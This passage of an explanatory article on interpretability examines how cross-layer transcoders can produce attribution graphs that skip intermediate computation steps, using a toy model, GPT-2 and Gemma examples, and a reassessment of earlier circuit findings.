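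A graph based on this transcoder would show a direct step from the inputs to the answer, with no contribution from $e$ or $g$. Erasing $e$ and $g$ before the second layer reads them changes the real network's answer to 0, but the transcoder's answer would still be 1. A per-layer transcoder trained for comparison learned the correct two steps.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining these, which is $\sqrt{N}$. Separate features for each layer would have a total length of $N$. With two layers, the length is about 1.4 for one shared feature and 2 in total for two separate ones. The difference in penalty is even larger for strongly active features, because the penalty for each feature levels off near a maximum. Having an already active early feature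 also write the results of later steps therefore adds little to the penalty.

Testing the output might not reveal the mistake. Removing the feature that recognises 1, −1, 1, −1 also removes $e$ and $g$, so the real second layer gives 0, as the incorrect graph predicts. To find the error, a researcher would have to change $e$ and $g$ while keeping the inputs and the rest of the feature's effect the same. A change in the output can therefore confirm that a feature matters without confirming the steps between that feature and the answer.

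### Signs of the same problem in language models

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence from real language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, as preliminary. When both kinds of transcoder were trained on GPT-2 small, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer.

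Graphs made with existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, on dozens of prompts, differed with the type of transcoder. All layers contributed about equally to the most likely answer with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with cross-layer ones. We would expect this shift if the cross-layer transcoder skipped steps in the model's computation. But cross-layer transcoders are also designed to combine repeated copies of the same information into one early feature, so some of the shift could be harmless.

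For example, Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph combines two groups of features, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. In the cross-layer graph, the prediction comes almost directly from features for individual words, as if the model had only memorised the text.

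The verb features aren't specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, so there is good evidence that the graph omits something that can affect Gemma's answer.

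It is less clear why the two graphs differ. The cross-layer transcoder may have skipped a step, or it may lack this feature, since any transcoder of limited size lacks many features. The researchers also concede that the per-layer graph could be the wrong one, and that it may include intermediate steps Gemma doesn't need for memorised text.

Their preferred remedy, which they hadn't tested, is to penalise the vectors for each layer separately, so that features are penalised more for writing to many layers. In a discussion of the work, another researcher reported trying something similar on Qwen3 and seeing little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent shortcuts across many layers and reduce the compute needed for training, but would lose some of the simplicity of cross-layer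 graphs.

### What the usual scores can detect

The two graph scores, replacement and completeness, wouldn't reveal the mistake in the toy model. Its transcoder makes no reconstruction errors, so the graph has no error nodes and both scores are perfect. In a real model, skipping steps may even raise the replacement score, because shorter paths tend to score higher.

Recent improvements in these scores are therefore hard to interpret. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute a fixed number of active features across the layers as needed. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008, compared with setting the number separately for each layer. Such results show that the features account for more of the model's activity,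 but they don't show that the features are connected correctly.

Matching the model's predictions has the same limitation. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) compared circuits in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the smallest lacked a type of circuit it calls extractive. To rule out a poor transcoder as the cause, it reports that the smallest model's replacement chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is much higher than the 50% for 18L, but Anthropic left out the easy tokens when measuring that figure. As the toy example shows, a replacement can choose the right token without the intermediate features, so even a near-perfect match doesn't prove that the smallest model lacks the circuit.

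*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that a graph explains the replacement model first, and the original only if the replacement is faithful. It compares this to studying a model organism, such as a mouse, to learn about another species. Anthropic's researchers make much the same point and call their graphs hypotheses. The paper also claims that the field judges faithfulness by whether the two models' outputs match. That isn't quite fair to Ameisen's team, who also measured how the two models respond to changes.

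### The Dallas and couplet results again

The toy example shows how a cross-layer transcoder can leave out steps, but it gives no reason to think that one would add a false "Texas" step in the Dallas example. The swap with "California" also tested this step directly, and the same step appears in the neuron-level circuit in Llama.

The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful. If the transcoder had included part of the two-step route in its "Dallas" features, the graph would contain the same direct edges even without a real shortcut. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it weakens both routes. A better test would suppress "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their normal level. If "Austin" stayed just as likely, the shortcut would probably be an artefact, and Haiku would rely on two-step reasoning more than the graph suggests.

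In the couplets, the main evidence also comes from changing an intermediate step. Injecting "green" at the newline changed the next line, which can't be explained by a transcoder that skips steps. The routes from the rhyme to the planned word and from the planned word to the end of the line are less certain, and either could contain steps that the graph omits. Skipped steps might also help explain why the team found no planned words in about half of the poems.

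This criticism most weakens conclusions based on something missing from a graph. One is the already tentative conclusion that Haiku guessed the cosine of 23423, which rests on the graph showing no calculation. The toy example shows that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a result perfectly without any features for the steps that led to it.
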